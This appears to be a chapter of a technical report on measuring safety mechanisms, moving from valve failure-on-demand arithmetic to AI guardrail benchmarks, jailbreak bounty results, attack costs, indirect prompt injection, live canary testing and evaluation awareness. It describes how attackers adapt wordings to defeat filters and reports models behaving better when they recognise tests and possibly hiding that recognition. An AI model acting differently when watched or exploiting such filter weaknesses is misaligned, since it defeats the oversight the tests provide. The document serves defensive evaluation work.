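The demand also has to reveal the relevant faults. Holding up a drill pipe shows that the ram can close, but not whether it would leak under the pressure of a blowout. Let C now be the coverage of an ordinary demand and its inspection, and M the average time between such demands. As long as faults are much rarer than demands, the formula that Jin and colleagues give for a single component is approximately

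PFD = CλM + (1 − C)λτ/2

The first term is not divided by two because these demands, like surprise tests, come at random times. The second is the usual term for scheduled tests, which are still needed to find the remaining faults.

Suppose operators also close the pipeline valve four times a year for ordinary reasons, at irregular times, and inspect it each time. The results below assume two hidden failures per million hours.

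| Checks on the valve | Average PFD | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds every fault | 0.0088 | 2 |
| Four demands a year that reveal every fault, no tests | 0.0044 | 2 |
| Four demands a year that reveal 60% of faults, plus the yearly test | 0.0061 | 2 |
| Four demands a year that reveal 60% of faults, no tests for 20 years | 0.073 | 1 |

The inspected demands are a useful addition to the yearly test, but they are a poor replacement for it unless they reveal nearly every fault. In the last row, the 40 percent of faults that ordinary use cannot reveal build up for 20 years and account for almost all of the PFD.

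Jin and colleagues also give an example of three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. Each sensor has five hidden failures per million hours, there are four demands a year, and staff check every sensor after each demand. Without scheduled tests, the PFD is 0.00068, which is within level 3. The example leaves out shared failures. If 10 percent of each sensor's hidden failures were shared, the PFD would rise by about 0.0011, which would move the sensors to level 2.

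Relying on demands can leave long gaps between checks, because nobody controls when demands come. If they come at random, four times a year on average, about one gap in seven lasts longer than six months. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest setting a maximum time between checks, after which staff do an ordinary test if no demand has occurred. Staff should also compare the actual number of demands with the number the designers assumed, and add tests if there have been too few demands.

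The inspections also cost money. If a demand has already stopped production, inspecting during the stoppage avoids the cost of a planned stop, but the plant needs technicians and equipment at short notice, perhaps in the middle of the night. Jin and colleagues think the plant may have to record the state of each component automatically.

False alarms could in principle count too, since they also make the mechanism act. Jin and colleagues leave them out of the calculation and warn against designs that rely on frequent false alarms to achieve a low probability of failure on demand (PFD). They want more research before the industry adopts any of this as standard practice. One obstacle is that the method depends on a systematic record of demands, and they had seen little evidence that plants keep one, even for the critical demands that plants are already supposed to monitor under the standards.

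## Learned safety filters and the benchmarks they are scored on

The safety filter on a busy chatbot faces many real harmful requests. The operator can record every message and the filter's decision on it, but the record does not show which messages were really harmful, and people would have to read a great many to find out. Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, whose messages are already labelled.

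### Training a filter and setting its threshold

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build such a filter, which it calls a guardrail. They list forbidden categories, such as violence or planning a crime, and collect labelled examples for each. They then fine-tune a language model on the examples, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The training set can be fairly small. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adapted GPT-2, an old language model, with 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts.

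The finished filter may check the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that checking the reply helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

Many filters give each message a score between 0 and 1 and block it if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried two thresholds on one filter, using harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role play or some other framing to get around a model's safety rules. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the share of harmless prompts the filter blocked from 6.8 to 3.7 percent, but it also cut the share of jailbreaks it caught from 71 to 60 percent.

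Other filters output verbal labels, but the operator still has to decide which labels to block. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels each message safe, unsafe or controversial. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found that it caught 47 percent of unsafe samples if they counted "controversial" as safe, and 84 percent if they counted it as unsafe. They prefer the second setting because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. But their figures imply that this setting raises the share of safe samples blocked from about 7 percent to about 46 percent, which is too high for most products.

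### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages the filter lets through, and is the counterpart of a valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages the filter blocks. Accuracy is the share of all messages the filter judges correctly, so it depends on what share of the test messages are harmful.

ToxicChat, one of the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis used, consists of real messages to a public chatbot, about 7 percent of them toxic. A filter that blocked nothing would therefore be about 93 percent accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested a filter that allowed 99.4 percent of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 percent of harmful ones. Its accuracy was 38 percent because most of the test prompts were harmful.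 At the same rates, it would be about 93 percent accurate on ToxicChat's mix of messages.

Harmful messages are probably much rarer still in many products. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. Out of a million messages:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 29,970 | 969,030 |

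The filter is 97 percent accurate, while blocking nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate. Only 3 percent of the messages it blocks are harmful. Engineers call this last figure the filter's precision, and they call the share of harmful messages caught its recall. Many comparisons combine the two in a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter's F1 score depends partly on its precision, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages in the benchmark. The score can therefore differ between two benchmarks even if the filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same on both.

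### What a benchmark score estimates

The chatbot filter in the first section missed 5 percent of its benchmark's 200 harmful requests. That figure estimates how often it would miss other harmful requests collected from the same sources and selected by the same criteria. Users' requests are not selected this way, so the filter may miss a different share of the harmful ones.

The formula for demands unlike the test, from the section on test conditions, applies here directly. If 20 percent of real harmful requests are unlike the benchmark and the filter misses half of those, then

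miss rate = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14

The true miss rate is 14 percent, nearly three times the 5 percent measured on the benchmark, and the unfamiliar fifth of requests accounts for 10 of those 14 percentage points. Enlarging the benchmark from 200 to 20,000 requests would narrow the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5 percent figure from about 3 to 9 percent down to 4.7 to 5.3 percent, but the miss rate on unfamiliar requests could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

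| Benchmark-like requests tested | Other requests tested | Range for the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2% to 27% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 4% to 24% |
| 200 | 50 | 11% to 18% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 11% to 17% |

The last two rows assume that the filter misses 25 of the 50 other requests. Those 50 requests narrow the range far more than the 19,800 extra benchmark requests do. The table also assumes that the operator knows the 20 percent share, which no benchmark can supply.

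Combining several benchmarks does not solve this problem unless the combination resembles real use. Artificial Analysis averages F1 scores from three test sets, weighting each set equally. One set has 5,083 real messages, and another has 450 handwritten prompts, more than half of which are harmless requests that contain alarming words. Equal weighting keeps the largest set from dominating the average, but probably no product receives messages in that mix.

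### Public prompts and new ones

Young ran ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets and included jailbreaks that people had posted online, harmful requests from an existing benchmark, and about 500 ordinary chats. The other 145 were written for the study, and 135 of them were labelled harmful. Many of those 135 presented the request as academic research or a company's security test.

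The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the best filter overall, fell from 91.0 percent on public prompts to 33.8 percent on new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by 6.5 points, and Young describes it as the best at generalising. However, more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7 percent of the new ones, so a filter that rarely blocks anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts.

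The last two columns below give a rough correction, estimated from Young's totals. The estimates assume that each filter treated the ten new harmless prompts as it treated the other harmless ones.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
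| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy but caught almost the same share of harmful prompts as before, so nearly all of its loss came from the change in the mix of prompts. Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. It did better than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, but it also blocked a third of the harmless ones.

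With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure for them is uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is far too little to explain a fall of 57 points. A more serious doubt is whether the new prompts resemble real ones. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to succeed. Some labels are also open to dispute. One prompt labelled harmful asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died, and a general-purpose filter without access to the shop's returns policy has no basis for blocking it. Young's list of sources also adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, although the reported accuracies fit the smaller total.

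Young also placed the prompts inside seven instruction templates. ShieldGemma 2B, a small filter from Google, was between 49 and 69 percent accurate depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five filters in this test but had the largest fall in accuracy on new prompts, which counts against Young's suggestion that stability may indicate how well a filter will handle new prompts.

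Instead of classifying a prompt, Granite Guardian 3.2 wrote an ordinary answer to it 11 percent of the time, and an NVIDIA filter did so 14 percent of the time. A simple count of misses would not describe this failure. Its effect in a real product depends on how the surrounding software handles output, such as a fake news article, that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

### Holding out whole datasets

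Young could not know what data the ten filters had been trained on. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, avoided this problem by training new filters. These were probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The training data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious.

In the usual kind of test, Fomin trained the probe on a random four-fifths of the prompts and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every prompt had been tested once. Each test prompt was left out of training, but thousands of others from the same dataset were included. In the second kind of test, he trained the probe on all the datasets except one and scored it on the one left out.

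He compared the two using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every malicious prompt above every harmless one has an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

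The probe's AUC was 0.996 with random splits, the usual test, and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the usual test had inflated it by 8.4 percentage points. The probe ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly in the first test and one in 11 in the second. Probes on three other language models showed gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The average combines datasets with very different results. The probe's accuracy on a dataset called jayavibhav was 69.1 percent when Fomin held that dataset out of training, and 94.5 percent when the probe had trained on other prompts from it. For another, called safeguard, the figures were 96.7 and 97.9 percent. These gaps are approximate, because the two tests used different selections of prompts from each dataset.

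An operator cannot work out even from the lower AUC how many attacks will get through, because that depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 91 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43 percent of those in HarmBench, both held-out benchmarks. Fomin reports that the best threshold also varied widely across held-out datasets. An operator who tunes the threshold on familiar data may therefore choose badly for new data, even if the filter still ranks most prompts correctly.

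A probe may do well on familiar datasets by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consisted of emails from the energy company Enron, so a probe could score well by learning to treat anything resembling an Enron email as safe. A separate classifier that Fomin trained identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time.

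Fomin is cautious about calling this the cause. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts. When he removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 point, since other features could replace them. He also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and the best improved held-out accuracy by 0.7 points.

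These results all come from Fomin's own probes, and a commercial filter with more varied training data might have a smaller gap. The results also depended on the underlying language model. A probe on one model caught 99 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out dataset of attacks that hide malicious instructions in data from software tools, while a probe on a smaller model caught none.

### Other benchmarks and other policies

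A filter's scores can differ considerably between large benchmarks. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open filters on 79,331 samples, and the share of unsafe samples caught ranged from 84 percent for a version of Qwen3Guard to 16 percent for MetaHateBERT. MetaHateBERT's low score is unsurprising, since its developers built it to detect hate speech and most of the samples concerned something else. Qwen3Guard caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 55 percent of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another benchmark. The next four filters in the ranking caught all 154, so those prompts are not unusually difficult.

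The labels in this comparison also have weaknesses. All the safe samples came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels depend on an automatic toxicity score. Harsh and colleagues counted a sample from this dataset as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, 91 percent of the benchmark would have been labeled unsafe, and with 0.7, only 24 percent. The score also averages the toxicity of a prompt and of the text that followed it, while the filters apparently judged the prompt alone, so a filter could be marked wrong for allowing a harmless prompt that was followed by toxic text.

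*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters against rules from more than 150 real policies in eight fields. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76 percent of violations in cybersecurity but only 4 percent of those based on the European Union's AI Act. Llama Guard 2, an older version, caught 53 percent of the AI Act violations. An operator therefore cannot assume that a newer filter is at least as good as the old one in every area. Language models wrote the test items, so the percentages may be different for messages written by people.

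Liu and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when the policy changes. They tested filters on a dataset that follows a widely used list of harms, and then on 2,333 prompts about financial services, with categories such as partiality in financial advice and disclosure of confidential information. In both tests they gave the filter the relevant policy. They also tested the general-purpose language models that the filters were built from.

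| Model | Miss rate, familiar policy | Miss rate, financial policy | F1, familiar | F1, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 45% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Its general-purpose counterpart | 10% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 19% | 37% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Its general-purpose counterpart | 10% | 21% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 10% | 26% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Its general-purpose counterpart | 18% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

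Granite Guardian's miss rate more than doubled, but its F1 score hardly changed because its precision rose from 0.80 to 0.96. On the financial policy, each of these general-purpose models missed fewer violations than the filter built from it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the special training made the filters overfit, meaning they had learned the training policy too closely to apply a different one.

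The misses were concentrated in categories unlike those in the familiar policy. The models' average miss rate was 57 percent for partiality in financial services, compared with 17 percent for personal data, which general policies also cover.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues vary the policy during training. They delete categories at random, or rewrite a rule so that a previously acceptable message now breaks it, and change the label to match. The filter then has to use the policy text to get the right answer. With this method, a small Llama model reached an F1 of 0.83 on the financial prompts, compared with 0.71 after ordinary training, and did equally well on the familiar policy. A small Gemma model scored 0.80 with this method and 0.75 after ordinary training, but it had scored 0.81 before any safety training.

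### Why scores fail to carry over

A filter may have been trained on the test prompts, because developers collect training data from public sources, including public benchmarks. If a filter has memorised 40 percent of a benchmark's harmful prompts and catches 70 percent of the rest, it will score 82 percent, even though it catches only 70 percent of the prompts it has not memorised. Young suspects such leakage but says that the study cannot prove it. Rewording the public prompts would be a partial check, since a filter that had memorised them should do worse. But rewording also removes the phrasing typical of a dataset, so a lower score would not show whether the filter had relied on memorised prompts or on that phrasing.

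Phrasing typical of a source can mislead even when no test data has leaked into training. Fomin controlled what his probes trained on and still found a large gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar sources. The probes might have relied on a source's format, typical length or common opening. Training on more data from the same sources would strengthen that reliance.

Sometimes a filter's training data lack a category of harmful input. Fomin found that Llama Guard caught 97 percent of direct harmful requests but only 27 percent of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document that the model reads. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta designed for attacks on the model itself, caught 37 percent of both. Developers can often fix this kind of gap by adding examples, if they know which category is missing.

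Some disagreements arise because definitions of harm differ, and the filter may be applying its own rules correctly. The refund request in Young's study and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label are both examples. To compare filters, researchers have to convert their various labels to "safe" and "unsafe", as *UniGuard* (2026) does, which makes some of these disagreements look like errors. Training can't settle them until the operator decides what the product should allow.

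### Better test sets

A sequestered test set can prevent leakage, because an outside body keeps the prompts secret, runs the filter and returns only a score. This protection weakens with repeated use, since developers can keep whichever version scores best. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 10 percent, for testing on 200 harmful prompts. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will appear to miss only about 6 percent, by luck. The outside body can limit submissions or replace the prompts regularly. It also has to draw the prompts from more sources than the public benchmarks used, since a secret set from the same sources would share their peculiarities.

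Testing on held-out sources, as Fomin did, shows how much a filter depends on familiar data. It suits developers better than customers because the filter must be retrained once for each source, which takes minutes for a probe but could be very expensive for a large model. A customer can instead ask for a list of the training sources and test the filter on data from other sources. Fomin warns that the method understates this dependence if the remaining sources were made in much the same way as the one held out.

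Neither kind of test shows what real users send, so the operator needs a labelled sample of live traffic. If reviewers find 500 harmful requests in a random sample and 100 are unlike anything in the benchmark, the operator can estimate the share in the formula at 20 percent. The operator can then measure the unknown miss rate by running the filter on those 100 requests.

Collecting the sample is laborious because harmful requests are rare. In the example with a million messages, reviewing the blocked ones would measure the false alarms but reveal none of the misses, and only about one in 19,400 of the allowed messages was harmful. Reviewers can save time by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold or that a second filter flagged, then weighting the results to correct for this selection. They should still read some messages at random, because the most worrying misses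 are those that scored far below the threshold.

Users also have a claim to privacy, and reviewers may not recognise a well-disguised harmful request. Even a good sample describes only the period it came from, and attackers can change the mix of requests by seeking out whatever the filter misses.

### Learned filters for robots

Robots use safety filters too. When a warehouse robot's planning software proposes a movement, the filter estimates how close it would bring the robot to a person or a shelf. If the distance is too small, the filter makes the robot brake instead, before the motors carry out the movement. Engineers can sometimes calculate the distance from the physics, but for a complicated robot they may train a neural network on simulated runs to estimate it.

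Because the network can be wrong, engineers add a safety margin, which they may choose by a statistical method called conformal prediction. They simulate 999 new runs and record how far the network overestimated the smallest distance in each. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th. If it is 12 centimetres, the filter subtracts 12 centimetres from all the network's estimates. The chance that the error on the next run exceeds the margin is at most 1 percent, however poor the network is, because larger errors in the simulated runs lead to a larger margin.

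This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary benchmark score, but it holds only if the next run comes from the same distribution as the 999. If the simulated floor was always dry, the guarantee doesn't cover a wet one. The filter can also change the distribution, because a robot that brakes often will reach positions it seldom reached in the original runs.

Engineers can extend the guarantee to the warehouse if they can put a limit on how much more common any situation is there than in the simulation. If no situation is more than ten times as common, the chance of an excessive error is at most ten times as high, or 10 percent. Engineers have to establish that limit from records of where the robot goes and what it meets there, because the 999 runs are not enough. There is no limit for a situation that never occurred in the simulation.

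Young cites RoboGuard, a filter for robots that take their plans from a language model, which reduced the execution of unsafe plans by 97.5 percent. Before applying that figure to another robot, an engineer would need to know how closely its tasks and surroundings match those in the test.

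## Learned filters against adversaries, updates and live operation

The safety margin on a warehouse robot's filter is based on the assumption that nobody is moving the shelves to make the robot crash. A similar assumption is usually reasonable for valves and generators, since people rarely time a pressure surge or a power cut to make them fail. But some people who send harmful requests to a chatbot want its filter to fail, and they can keep trying until it does.

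### Demands chosen to defeat the filter

Suppose a filter misses one in 200 harmful requests in a random sample. Someone who made about 138 independent attempts, each with that chance of success, would have an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it, so the filter's miss rate on their requests rises from 0.5 percent to nearly 100 percent. If they post the wording online, other people can use it too.

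An attacker can send only unfamiliar requests, which makes u 100 percent in the formula for demands unlike the test, and can then look for those with the highest miss rate, q. The average miss rate over sampled requests therefore does not limit how often the filter fails against someone trying to defeat it. Defences with strong published scores have often failed when testers adapted their attacks to them.

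A more useful figure is the effort it takes to find a failure, in hours, money or attempts. Safes have long been rated this way, for example as able to resist an expert with tools for 15 or 30 minutes.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), measures the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Its main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice would need detailed answers to many questions to make such a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong.

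In one illustration, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Independence is doubtful, because a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, where a single method works on nearly every step.

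### Hours, attempts and dollars

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype filter. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level of detail.

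From usage logs and the testers' own accounts, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. That averages about 26 hours each, and a determined attacker might spend far longer. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so few customers would have accepted it. A later version, which the testers had not attacked, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and, together with the model's own training, blocked over 95 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts.

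*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next round of tests, which used eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
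| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust of the four, but there were too few failures to be sure of that. If it were no better than the earlier design, testers would have found about 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The bounty rules, the questions and the chatbot behind the filter also changed between some of the tests.

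The third design in the table shows the risk of relying on bounties alone. In 569,000 attempts, no tester in the programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports a similar pattern in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. That much work would deter a casual user but probably not a committed one.

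In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimates what an attacker with its own automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

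These prices depend heavily on the attacker's skill. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. When experts guided the attacks, 500 on each model produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

FAR.AI says that its result for the two strongest models does not certify that they are safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol does have a universal jailbreak, which got the model to help with cyberattacks. When a search takes great effort and finds nothing, it shows only that one way of searching takes great effort, and another attacker may know an easier way.

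### Retesting after an update

Developers often change a filter or the chatbot behind it, and usually rerun the same benchmark after each change. Software engineers call this regression testing. A good result shows that the new version still handles the cases the old one handled. Staff need to compare the two versions case by case, because the score stays the same if an update corrects six old misses and introduces six new ones.

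Many developers also add each failure they find to the test set. This helps them notice if an old fault returns, but it makes new versions look better than they are. Suppose two versions each miss 5 percent of harmful requests, and half of their misses are the same. On a test set made up of the old version's misses, the new version would fail only half the time, although it is no safer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied such a test set at OpenAI, made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The test set correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of the 13, about as well as chance.

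Their alternative is to take recent conversations with the old model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad ones. This predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, but it was less accurate about the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change, and it predicted one kind of misbehaviour at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

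Operators can test a filter on current traffic in a similar way. In a shadow deployment, the new filter judges real messages, but its decisions don't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month and found that the final version would have refused 0.05 percent of traffic. That figure mostly reflects false alarms, rather than how often the filter misses messages it should refuse.

Replayed traffic also contains few rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

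Some changes call for new test cases because the old ones no longer cover what the filter has to do:

| Change | Why earlier results may not apply |
|---|---|
| New chatbot model | It may be able to give harmful answers that the old one could not, and a probe that reads the model's internal signals needs retraining |
| New policy | Messages that the filter was right to allow may now break the rules |
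| New language | Nobody may have measured the miss rate in it |
| New tool | Harmful instructions may arrive in a web page or file instead of coming from the user |
| New pattern of use | The mix of requests changes, for instance when a company starts using a general chatbot for medical advice |

Williams and colleagues add world events and seasonal changes to the reasons for retesting, because these can alter the traffic even when the developer has changed nothing. A report of a new jailbreak should also prompt fresh tests. These should include similar attacks, or the developer may block only the exact wording in the report. AI Frontiers argues that developers need proper channels for outside researchers to report jailbreaks before and after release.

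### The filter as part of a system

A filter protects users only if it is switched on, receives every message, and can stop the ones it flags. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the harmful messages it receives, but only 99 percent of traffic passes through it and the surrounding software acts on 99.5 percent of its alarms. The system then stops 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 93.6 percent, of harmful messages. The average loss is small, but an attacker who finds a route used by the unfiltered 1 percent can send everything through it.

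Anthropic's first bounty programme uncovered a fault of this kind. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues found that the filter had flagged the harmful replies. A programming error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter flagged a reply. A benchmark that scored only the filter's decisions would have counted these replies as correctly caught.

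Staff can find some of these faults by checking logs. If the chatbot answered a million messages yesterday and the filter recorded only 990,000 decisions, 10,000 messages bypassed it. Staff also need to know what happens when the filter is overloaded, since some software lets a message through if it gets no decision in time.

A more direct check is to send test messages through the live system. In a simple version of this, staff check that antivirus software is running by using a harmless file that most products treat as a virus. For a chatbot, staff could write messages that the filter should block but that contain no dangerous information, and send them at intervals through the same routes as customers' messages. They would keep a separate list of the test messages so that nobody investigates the test account or counts the tests as real attacks.

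The filter must not have access to the mark that identifies a test. Otherwise it might block the message because of the mark, and the system could pass much as Volkswagen's cars did. A fixed signal that the filter always blocks, like the antivirus file, can still be used to check the connections, but it doesn't show whether the filter recognises harmful content.

These tests find disconnected filters quickly. If a configuration error disconnects the filter once a year on average and staff take a month to notice, the chatbot runs without a filter about 8 percent of the time. Hourly tests would reveal the fault after half an hour on average, reducing that share to about 0.006 percent. The filter's benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

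The tests cover only the routes that staff use. Typing a test message into the website does not check the phone app or the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the model. To test both stages of a two-stage filter, staff need to include some messages that the first stage should pass on to the second. Passing hourly tests with the same message for a year shows that the filter was connected and still blocked that message, but not that it would block a new kind of attack.

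### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot's safeguards usually include training the language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers test this training by sending the model harmful requests or placing it in invented situations where it could misbehave. A model that can tell these tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave better in the tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models' area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89; guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model did best. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

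Conventional tests may be even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of those in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. It labeled 5.1 percent of the researchers' replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

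The models in these studies were asked directly, and a model that can answer a direct question may not consider that question unprompted, or may not act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signals of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that it affects what they do.

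There is some evidence that AI models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and it misbehaved more. OpenAI reports that a training method cut the rate of covert actions by its o3 model in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but cautions that the model may also have become better at recognising tests.

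Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model more careful. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one open model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

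A pass is weaker evidence the more of the tests the model treated differently from real use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, which would ordinarily put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on its failure rate. In one group of tests for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 27 percent of the time. If we discard that share of the passes and trust the rest, 730 remain and the limit rises to 0.4 percent. If we instead discard the 99 percent that a model can identify as tests when asked, ten remain and the limit is 26 percent.

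The lower figure is probably too optimistic, because a model may act on a suspicion that it is being tested without writing it down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that monitoring only their output would miss such behaviour. The higher figure assumes that the model behaves differently whenever it could recognise a test, which no one has shown. Developers can narrow the gap by making tests more like real use and by repeating some of them with the relevant internal signals suppressed. Li and colleagues also want developers to publish, alongside each test's results, how easily models recognise the test.

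### Safety cases

None of these kinds of evidence is enough to justify releasing a system. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a filter, the developer might argue that it catches ordinary harmful requests, that defeating it takes more effort than most attackers will make, that all traffic passes through it, and that staff will notice and repair failures soon enough.

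*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to turn testers' effort into an estimate of risk. The developer first estimates how much harm people would do without the AI system, given how long it would take them and how willing they are to spend that time. The developer then estimates the harm if the system is available, allowing for the time that the safeguards add for an attacker. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

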